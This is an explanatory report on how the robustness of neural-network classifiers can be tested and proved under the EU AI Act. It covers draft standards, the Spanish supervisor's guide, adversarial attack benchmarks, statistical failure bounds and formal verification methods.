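| Stability | Does the output stay the same when the input changes? | A photograph of a car still gets the label "car" after a rotation of 5 degrees |
| Sensitivity | How far does the output move when the input changes? | An insulin pump's dose stays within the manufacturer's recommended limits |
| Relevance | Which parts of the input influence the output, and are they the right ones? | An X-ray model responds to the lungs and not to a label in the corner |
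| Reachability | Can a system that acts repeatedly end up in a stated set of situations? | A robot arm never enters the space where a person stands |

A robustness certificate proves stability, so it addresses one of the four. More stability is not always better. A note to the draft's definitions associates stability with changes that are noise and sensitivity with changes that carry information. If a shadow on an X-ray grows because a tumour has grown, the model's output should change. A certificate that covered this change as well as harmless ones would prove that the output stays the same when the tumour grows. The perturbation set should therefore contain only changes that don't alter the correct answer, and identifying them takes medical knowledge rather than mathematics.

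The draft says that formal methods apply to all types of neural network, but acknowledges that they can be hard to scale and that their use on neural networks is still an active research field. A more basic limit is that most proofs are local. AESIA explains that a local guarantee holds around the tested sample and does not extend to other samples. For example, a provider with proofs for 1,000 X-rays has no proof for the next patient's X-ray. A global property covers every valid input, but it is harder to specify, especially when single features, such as the brightness of one pixel, mean nothing by themselves.

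### Thresholds without numbers

Part 3 of the series covers statistical methods. ISO circulated a draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), in December 2025. Voting on it has closed; ISS gives the closing date as 28 April 2026. ISO still lists the standard as under development, so the final text may differ.

The draft has firm rules about procedure. The organisation must specify its robustness objectives and metrics at the start, define thresholds, and justify those thresholds in writing. Before deployment, it must check each part of the domain against the relevant threshold and test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones. For example, a camera system that copes with rain and darkness separately may still fail on a rainy night. After deployment, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and apply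 the same thresholds again, more often where the risk is higher.

It must also consider what happens when the network moves to different hardware, because a chip that rounds numbers more coarsely can change the outputs. AESIA notes that rounding also affects proofs, since a guarantee worked out for exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer unless the proof tool allows for rounding.

The draft describes five ways to measure robustness. Two of them, which estimate how well a model separates its data and how curved its output space is, serve only to compare models and not to show that one is robust enough. The other three work with a threshold:

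- The organisation measures performance under normal and disturbed conditions, and the drop must stay below the threshold.
- It applies a specific change to many inputs, such as swapping neighbouring letters in a text, and the share of failures must stay below the threshold.
- It estimates the probability that a random disturbance violates the required property, and this must stay below a critical probability.

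In each case the organisation must set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the context and good practice. The draft gives no values. Suppose a system recognises 94% of road signs in clear weather and 90% in fog. With a drop of four percentage points, it counts as robust if the threshold is five points but not if it is three. A system that falls from 60% to 59% would pass more easily, even though it recognises far fewer signs in fog.

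Fixing the threshold in advance prevents the worst abuse, but not all of it. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start may set one during development, after a baseline evaluation of performance. It can then choose a threshold slightly below what the model roughly achieves. This would probably also satisfy Article 9(8) of the AI Act, as long as the threshold existed before the formal test. The main safeguard is the written justification, but for most Annex III uses no outsider reads it before the system goes on sale.

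The draft covers adversarial robustness in a two-sentence clause at the end. An organisation can measure it as the misclassification rate under perturbations of a fixed maximum size, created with methods such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent. Both methods calculate damaging changes to the input from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to each input value. Researchers introduced them in 2014 and 2017. The clause also lists "mechanistic interpretability" as a way to create perturbations, which is odd because mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks work internally, not an attack method.

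The two sentences use the verb "can", which in ISO's drafting rules expresses a possibility, not a requirement. They do not specify how many steps an attack should take, how many times to restart it, or whether to adapt it to the model's defences. These choices can change the measured rate a great deal, so two laboratories could follow the clause and get quite different results for the same model. Readers would learn more about a model's resistance to attack from a standard that fixed these settings than from one that fixed only the threshold.

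### What a national supervisor accepts

AESIA's guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, is the closest thing to a supervisor's view of good evidence. It came from Spain's regulatory sandbox, in which companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements together. The guide is not binding, and AESIA intends to update it once standards exist. In it, AESIA names the joint draft on accuracy and robustness as the future basis for such assessments, but the committee has since split that draft in two.

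The guide sets out a six-step cycle in which the provider establishes objectives and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider repeats the cycle until it is. This is sensible engineering, but if the provider keeps using the same test data, each round of changes fits the model more closely to those data, and passing the final test is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The guide calls for validation data that the provider did not use in training, but this does not prevent the problem if the provider consults the same validation data in every round.

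AESIA works through two imaginary systems, one of which helps the police detect false crime reports. To test this system, the provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each with random words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and checks whether the classification changes. This is a fair test of accidental variation in wording, though some replacements will alter the meaning, in which case the classification should change. It is a weak test of manipulation, because a person who wants a false report to pass would choose the words carefully. Random sampling covers almost none of the more than 10^56 ways to replace ten words in a 200-word report from a vocabulary of 10,000.

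The provider of this system also applies what the guide calls a formal method. The provider uses word frequencies to build a function that gives the right answer for every report in a control group, then compares the AI's answers with the function's, both inside and outside the group. Under the international standard, this would not count as a formal method, because the provider proves nothing about the model. Comparing the model with a simpler classifier may be useful, but it leaves every report outside the comparison unchecked.

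The other system ranks employees for promotion. Its provider concludes that no suitable formal method is available and uses statistical and empirical methods instead. The provider also plans for missing data, with alerts about employees whose records contain less data than average and an alternative ranking that estimates what is missing. These measures directly address the errors and inconsistencies that Article 15(4) covers, and for this kind of system they probably protect people better than any proof about small changes to the inputs.

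In the general part of its guide, however, AESIA describes local and global robustness as equally important for a high-risk system and tells providers to verify both. It defines global robustness as a guarantee over all valid inputs, which statistical and empirical methods cannot supply, so the promotion system falls short of the guide's recommendation. This shortfall is probably acceptable because providers have to verify both only in line with the state of the art for the type of model. AESIA, Spain's supervisor, therefore seems willing to accept evidence without proofs if the provider explains why proofs are impractical.

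The guide's section "Certification of model robustness" recommends the Hippocratic License, the RAIL licences and a seal from the Ethicas foundation. The licences are contracts that forbid harmful uses of software or models, so attaching one to a system provides no evidence about whether its output changes when its input does. The guide covers proof methods quite thoroughly in an annex. It distinguishes complete methods, which give an exact answer, from incomplete ones, which handle larger networks but may fail to prove a property that is true.

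### One standard for all systems, or one for each use?

All these documents leave the provider to choose the perturbations and thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues think this is a flaw in the whole approach. In their view, robustness depends on which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand, so it is not a fixed property of a system. Both vary with the use, the data and the type of model, so a standard that covers every case can offer only general directions, which leave room for arbitrary choices and superficial compliance.

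They illustrate this with two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The task and type of model were similar, but the tests had almost nothing in common. Researchers tested one network, which identified kidney cancer in tissue slides, against six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The other network looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images to see how well it performed on a different population.

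The comparison shows how much the tests can vary, but not that they should, because the two teams had different research questions. Article 15 covers both attacks and unfamiliar populations, so a company that sold either system in the EU would have to consider both. A general standard could require that, but it could not easily specify how large a drop between Shenzhen and the United States is acceptable. The argument for specific standards is much stronger on that point.

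Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that set principles and terms, and standards for each domain that list the relevant disturbances and suitable tests. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of methods and benchmarks, to which providers could add their experience. The repository would go out of date more slowly than a printed standard, but it would not have the same legal weight. The Commission cites a particular dated version of a standard, so a repository that changes every month could not give providers a presumption of conformity. Tamponi and colleagues accept this and treat the contributions as informative only. Authorities might still later judge providers by tests that the providers had suggested, so someone independent would have to review the suggestions.

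The case for general standards is largely practical. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Such standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, and a company selling software to both hospitals and banks would need to learn only one set. CEN and CENELEC have had trouble finishing even these, so a separate robustness standard for every use in Annex III is hardly realistic before 2027. The committee appears to be keeping the general approach. The abstract for the new accuracy part, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes it as "not specific to any particular sector", and the robustness part will probably be general too.

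The research centre also expects these general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", which Tamponi and colleagues consider barely feasible for requirements that general. They cite the checklist for assessing harmonised standards, under which the mandatory parts must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Whether a rule such as "set a threshold in advance and justify it" meets that condition depends on whether only the procedure has to be clear or also how high the threshold must be. An assessor can easily check that the provider set a threshold and wrote down its reasons, but cannot tell from the rule whether the threshold was high enough.

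A general standard could still be much more specific than the present drafts without setting requirements for each sector. The committee already has a separate project on evaluating computer vision systems, which groups systems by task. A robustness standard could likewise set a minimum attack strength for testing image classifiers, require providers to state the perturbation set with every result, and require any provider of a small model who offers no proof to explain why. Providers would still decide what failure rate is acceptable, but an authority could at least compare the figures of two providers of the same kind of system.

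## What can attack tests and failure counts show?

An authority can compare two providers' failure rates only if it knows how each looked for failures, because a system can do very well on one kind of test and terribly on another. A provider can search for the most damaging input, as an attacker would, which produces evidence about attacks. It can also draw disturbances at random and count how often the system fails, which produces evidence about accidents.

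### Searching for the worst input

Attack tests treat the search as an optimisation problem. A classifier's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Developers train a model by adjusting the weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large, while staying inside the perturbation set:

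maximise L(x + d, y), with no entry of d larger than ε in size

Here x is the original input, y the correct class, d the change and L the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient of the loss once, then moves every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For the linear classifier with the score 2a − b + 0.5, this single step finds the worst corner of the square, because each input has the same effect everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way, so a step in the right direction can overshoot.

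Suppose a model takes one input, x, and answers "yes" whenever its score, (x − 0.6)² − 0.04, is above zero. At x = 0, it correctly answers "yes". If the attacker may move x by up to 1, FGSM jumps to x = 1, where the score is 0.12 and the answer is still "yes". Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and moves the input back into the perturbation set whenever it leaves. With steps of 0.25, PGD reaches x = 0.5 after two steps, where the score is −0.03 and the answer changes. PGD can also fail, for instance by settling at a local minimum where the score is still positive, so testers usually restart it from several random points.

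AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of these choices by using a fixed set of four attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) lists them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

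The choice of attack makes a large difference to measured accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes results for a defended classifier that gets 86.1% of unaltered images right. The same model's accuracy was 62.3% under FGSM, 53.9% under PGD with 20 steps, 51.8% with 100 steps and 49.1% under AutoAttack.

A failed attack shows only that one search found no change that fools the model. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the model would classify correctly under every change in the perturbation set. For the classifier above, the true figure could be 49% or 30%, and failed attacks alone cannot rule out the lower one. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

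### Defences that passed weak tests

Researchers have often concluded that a model was robust because an attack failed, when the attack had usually failed because the defence hid the gradient. Suppose a developer makes the linear classifier round a and b to one decimal place before it calculates the score. Tiny changes no longer affect the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to change the inputs. The model is still vulnerable, because a = 0.4 and b = 1.6 give a score of −0.3. An attacker can find that point by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

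In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" and looked for it in nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on it, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training.

Their paper also lists warning signs that an assessor can check without inventing a new attack. Something is wrong with the test if a one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack, if an attacker without the weights does better than one with them, or if the model still answers correctly when the attacker may change the image without limit.

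The natural remedy was the adaptive attack, which the tester designs for one particular defence. By 2020 many papers on defences included one. That year, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues tested thirteen defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks, and got around all of them. They had picked the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail. The same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

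In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) described a defence that a top computer security conference had accepted, although the defence paper's own figures showed that the evaluation was faulty. The evaluation code had a bug, and changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

Expert reviewers had approved all of these papers. A notified body or a market surveillance authority could easily make the same mistake, and a provider that assesses itself has less reason to look for it. Attack results are more convincing if the person running the attacks wanted to break the model, and if the technical documentation is detailed enough for someone else to try again.

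### The best results on record

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains a public leaderboard of attack results for image classifiers. It generally accepts only models that give the same output every time, have usable gradients and do not run an optimisation for each input, because defences without these properties often just make gradient attacks harder. It makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing.

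| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy of the leading model on unaltered images | Its accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. The leaderboard's ordinary comparison models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet score 0.00% under attack, so the progress is real. But the best ImageNet model still gets about four in ten images wrong under attack, including those it would get wrong anyway. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

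These figures can also fall without any change to the model. RobustBench aims to show the "best known robust accuracy" and invites attacks stronger than AutoAttack. Bunzel ranks the same models by AutoAttack alone, which puts models using a technique called MeanSparse first on both CIFAR-10 (75.28%) and ImageNet (62.12%). On RobustBench, those models rank second on CIFAR-10 (73.10%) and third on ImageNet (58.92%), presumably because stronger attacks succeeded where AutoAttack failed. If a provider had set a 60% threshold for the ImageNet model, it would have passed on the AutoAttack figure and failed on the RobustBench one.

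AutoAttack is still the strongest candidate for a "generally acknowledged" attack test of image classifiers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes it as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". The draft ISO text on statistical methods gives the weaker attacks FGSM and PGD as examples and does not mention AutoAttack. No attack test is as widely accepted for software that sorts CVs or scores credit applications.

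Bunzel also compared the accuracy of 186 robust models on ordinary images with that of ordinary models. Where figures were available for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the images and the perturbation set. A provider would have to justify a loss of that size under Article 15(1) of the AI Act.

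Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee resistance to bad weather either. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the figures for three models trained to resist attacks were 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but fog is an exception. A provider could therefore have good evidence under Article 15(5), which covers attackers, and still have a serious problem under Article 15(4), which covers errors and faults.

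### What a clean test record proves

Accuracy under attack is also an estimate from a sample. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model classified 46 of 50 images correctly before any attack, and still classified 26 of the 50 (52%) correctly after two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The model's leaderboard accuracy under attack is 59.53%, even though the full test is harder. A sample of 50 images is too small to distinguish the two percentages.

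The uncertainty is easiest to calculate when there are no failures. A system that fails in 0.1% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing 3,000 independent random tests in a row. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 such tests can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n.

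Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method, the exact binomial bound, in 1934. For k failures in n tests, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. One failure in 3,000 tests gives a bound of about 0.16%, and three failures give 0.26%. For a range with a lower and an upper limit, the tester uses 2.5% at each end. The 26 successes in 50 then give a range from about 37% to 66%, which includes 59.53%. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it. Over many test campaigns, the bound will be correct at least 95% of the time.

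That guarantee depends on how the tester collects the sample. A camera taking 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds of one drive, but they show nearly the same scene, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Even if every test was independent, a failure rate measured on Spanish roads in summer does not bound the rate on Finnish roads in January.

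It also assumes a single planned test. Suppose a provider retrains its model whenever a test of 3,000 trials produces a failure, and each version has a true failure rate of 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the first 14 versions passes is about 51%, although none of them is better than the others.

A low failure rate on random inputs doesn't limit an attacker, who can choose inputs deliberately. With changes of up to 0.52, the linear classifier fails on fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, yet an attacker who knows the weights succeeds every time. If failures are instead counted under an attack such as PGD, the binomial bound covers only how often PGD succeeds on similar images, and a better attack may succeed more often.

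Very rare failures are hard to measure even without an attacker. To show a rate below one in a billion by counting, a tester needs about 3 billion tests without a failure. ISO/IEC (2025) mentions a shortcut called multi-level splitting. The tester estimates the chance of getting part of the way to a failure, then the chance of getting further from there, and multiplies the results. For example, nine stages with a 10% chance each give a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. But the draft describes such methods as "not sound", meaning that they cannot guarantee that the model has the property being tested.

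### A failure rate as evidence of compliance

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage legal test based on failure rates. In Stage One, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input variations the system must handle, ε. In Stage Two, the developer uses two sampling tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. Neither tool needs the model's weights, so an outside body could repeat the test. The result, which Levy and Perl call a certificate, is a statistical estimate and not a robustness certificate in the mathematical sense.

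RoMA starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transforms them if they don't. It uses the curve to calculate how often this confidence would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of inputs from one category and averages the results. It adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

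RoMA's weak point is its assumption that the confidence values follow a normal curve. Suppose it tests 1,000 copies, and the confidence in the wrong answer averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, so under a normal curve the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion. Counting failures alone would support a bound of only 0.3%. The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond any value the tester saw, which no test of those 1,000 values can confirm. Levy and Perl accept that the guarantee does not hold when the values are not normally distributed, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

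Their numerical evidence comes from earlier studies of RoMA. Researchers tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, which are small enough for another method to calculate the true probabilities. RoMA's estimates differed from these by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of language models with random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%, even though the underlying values were not normally distributed. This accuracy is good for failure rates of several per cent, but it is not evidence that RoMA can estimate a rate of one in a billion, because an error of one percentage point is ten million times that rate.

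The paper's case study, an automatic emergency braking system, nevertheless uses a target of one in a billion. Levy and Perl take this figure from aviation, where it applies to each hour of operation, and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. This is a sensible way to set priorities. If scratches affect 0.1% of driving but cause a failure in 1% of those cases, they contribute ten times as much risk as constant sensor noise with a failure rate of one in a million.

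The case study describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate. It also compares a rate per altered image with a target per hour, although a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. The paper notes that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance, but does not calculate it. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. At a million a second, that would take more than 70,000 years, so the test would be impossible to carry out. A margin of 1% at the same confidence would require about 23,000 photographs, which is practical.

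Levy and Perl claim that their certificate meets the need for evidence under Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, but it meets only part of that need. Its format suits the Act, because Article 9(8) requires probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets in advance, and a stated δ with a repeatable test is much easier to check than a description of good engineering practice. However, gRoMA tests only inputs that the model already classifies correctly, so a braking system that missed one pedestrian in twenty in perfect weather could still pass. The method also deliberately leaves out attacks, so it provides no evidence for Article 15(5). It could support a provider's case under Article 15(4), but only for the disturbances in the sample.

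Stage One also has no basis in the Act as it stands, because the provider, not an authority, chooses the threshold. A harmonised standard or the Commission's common specifications could change that by setting values of δ for particular uses. In Stage Two, a provider could replace RoMA by counting failures on a fresh random sample, including inputs that the model gets wrong without any disturbance, and reporting the exact binomial bound. That bound would be far higher than one in a billion, but it would not depend on an assumed distribution.

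## How can robustness be proved by analysing the network?

Attack tests and failure counts cover only the inputs that somebody ran. A tool with the network's weights can instead analyse a whole perturbation set at once. For the linear classifier with two inputs, this took one line of arithmetic. Neural networks are not linear, so most proof methods replace them, piece by piece, with something linear.

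A classifier calculates a score for each class and picks the class with the highest one. To prove robustness, a tool has to show that the correct class y keeps the highest score on the whole perturbation set S. For every wrong class j:

minimum over x′ in S of [F_y(x′) − F_j(x′)] > 0

F_y and F_j are the network's scores for its original answer y and another class j. An attack such as PGD finds one bad input, so it gives an upper limit on the minimum of F_y − F_j over the input set. A proof needs a lower limit. If that limit is above zero for every j, no input in the set changes the answer.

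A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. With an incomplete verifier, a provider only misses some certificates it might have had, whereas an unsound verifier makes every certificate doubtful.

### Why exact verification is hard

Most of the networks in this research use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit is either on or off. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the whole network is linear and the earlier arithmetic applies. But 300 units that could each be on or off allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

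A good verifier rules out most combinations without examining them, but probably no method can do so for every network. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which Guy Katz and four colleagues proved in 2017. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. Here the solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network.

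The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle is a list of conditions such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The unit ReLU(q − p − r) is 1 if the example condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units per variable rule out values in between, because ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A complete verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, which nobody knows how to do.

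This result concerns the worst case. An annual contest between verifiers included 100 problems built in this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). NP-completeness means that any given tool will probably fail on some networks, but a provider can't tell from this whether its own network is one of them.

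### Intervals and linear relations

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, one layer at a time. Suppose a small network has inputs a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −0.1 and 0.1, and calculates:

output = ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b) + 0.3

The answer is "yes" if the output is positive. Both a − b and a + b lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so both units are on and their outputs have the same ranges. The lowest possible output is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and the highest is 0.7. Because this range includes negative numbers, the method cannot prove whether the answer is always "yes".

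The lower limit is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest a − b, which needs a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, with the largest a + b, which needs a = 1.1. No input has both values of a. This happens because intervals do not record that the two units share their inputs.

A better method keeps the formulas, which here takes hardly more work than the failed attempt. Since both units are on, the output is (a − b) − (a + b) + 0.3, which simplifies to 0.3 − 2b. With b between −0.1 and 0.1, the output lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is always positive and the network is robust on this set.

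### When a unit could be on or off

Now let a range from 0 to 0.2 instead. Both a − b and a + b can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, so neither unit is certainly on or off, and no single formula describes the output. Linear relaxation deals with this by trapping each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If z is the number that enters the unit, then for z between −0.1 and 0.3:

sz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 0.1), for any slope s from 0 to 1

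The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. To find the lowest possible output, the tool uses the lower line for the unit that adds to the output and the upper line for the one that subtracts from it. The result is a linear function of a and b, whose minimum is easy to find:

- With s = 0, the lower limit is 0, which proves nothing.
- With s = 1, it is 0.05, which proves the output positive.
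- With s = 0.75, it is 0.075, the best that these lines allow. The true minimum is 0.1.

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and four colleagues published in 2018, applies this idea to deep networks. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each undecided ReLU with a line, until only a linear function of the inputs remains. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of these lines to get the best limit. Each replacement loses some precision, so the limits get worse as networks get deeper. They also get worse as the perturbation set grows, because more units become undecided.

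Suppose the constant in the output is 0.21 instead of 0.3. The true minimum is then 0.01, so the network is still robust, but the best limit from the lines is −0.015. Branch and bound gets past this by splitting the problem into cases:

- If a + b is at most zero, the second unit is off. The output is ReLU(a − b) + 0.21, which is at least 0.21.
- If a + b is at least zero, the second unit equals a + b. The first is at least a − b, so the output is at least 0.21 − 2b, and that is at least 0.01.

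Both cases give a positive output, which completes the proof. On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting the cases it can't settle until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. At worst, every split doubles the number of cases. The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Its β part uses the condition from each split, such as a + b ≥ 0, when calculating the limits. The tool runs many cases in parallel on a graphics card.

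Another approach is to use a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, each undecided ReLU gets an extra variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and linear inequalities tie the unit's output to that variable. The solver then searches for the input with the lowest margin. Solvers can exploit relations between many units at once, but they slow down quickly as the number of undecided units grows, so α,β-CROWN uses one only for smaller networks. The verifier NeuralSAT instead uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off units is impossible, it records the reason and skips every later case that contains the same conflict.

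### Training networks so that proofs succeed

An ordinary network often has so many undecided units that the bounds are too loose to prove robustness, even if the network is robust. Developers can avoid this by including the proof method in training. They calculate interval bounds for the scores, combine the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that combination.

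Adversarial training uses the loss at whatever input the attack found, which underestimates the worst-case loss, while interval bounds overestimate it. Training only on the overestimate constrains the network so heavily that it loses a lot of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Many newer methods therefore combine the two losses.

Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with one such mixture, MTL-IBP. Researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It gave no answer in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. At 1,000 seconds each, those cases alone would take one machine almost 35 days.

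The unresolved cases can also change which network looks better. For changes of up to 2/255 to each colour value, one CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and a wider version had 60.28%. But the verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the first network and 14.33% for the second. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower one. A provider required to reach 65% certified accuracy would have to choose the narrower network, although the wider one might be more robust.

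Progress has been slow lately. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses an adversarially trained network to guide the training of a second network, and beats the best earlier certified accuracy for ReLU networks by 0.37 percentage points on average. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses a similar technique and describes such gains as in line with the best recent advances. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that results for larger perturbations have stalled, and that the oldest methods do much better than their inventors reported when properly tuned. It recommends training networks that are quick to verify rather than extending time limits to prove a few more cases.

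### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network can also be built so that it needs no verifier. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If the gap between the two highest scores is M, and distances are straight-line (Euclidean), the answer cannot change within a radius of:

M / (√2 × L)

The formula includes √2 because one score can fall while the other rises. With L = 1, a gap of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.141, or 36/255, which researchers often report. The calculation needs only the scores, so every new input gets a certificate as soon as the network has classified it, whereas a verifier's proofs cover only a set of test images.

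Finding a useful L is harder. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which makes the radius very small. The usual remedy is to build every layer with a constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices suit this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the matrices orthogonal throughout training and combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting it sideways, up or down. The paper scales this design to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the design certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 35.0% for LiResNet, a 2023 design.

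The table gives the best of the MTL-IBP results and the LipNeXt results. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Images | Allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 to each value | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 to each value | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 to each value | MTL-IBP | 41.89% | 28.35% |
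| CIFAR-10 | Distance of 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance of 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet | Distance of 36/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | Distance of 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Distance of 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 figures look much better partly because the allowed change is much smaller. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.74, more than twelve times 36/255. A distance of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 levels out of 255, or every value to change by less than one level. The results also rely on extra training images from a generative model. Without those images, LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy is 85.0% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 73.2%.

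*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes that SortNet, a 2022 network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, still does better than MTL-IBP for changes of 8/255 to each value, with a certified accuracy of about 40%. For the same perturbation set, the leading model on RobustBench reaches almost 74% accuracy under attack. Developers therefore have to choose between a network that seems much more robust and one with a much better guarantee, because nobody yet knows how to build one with both.

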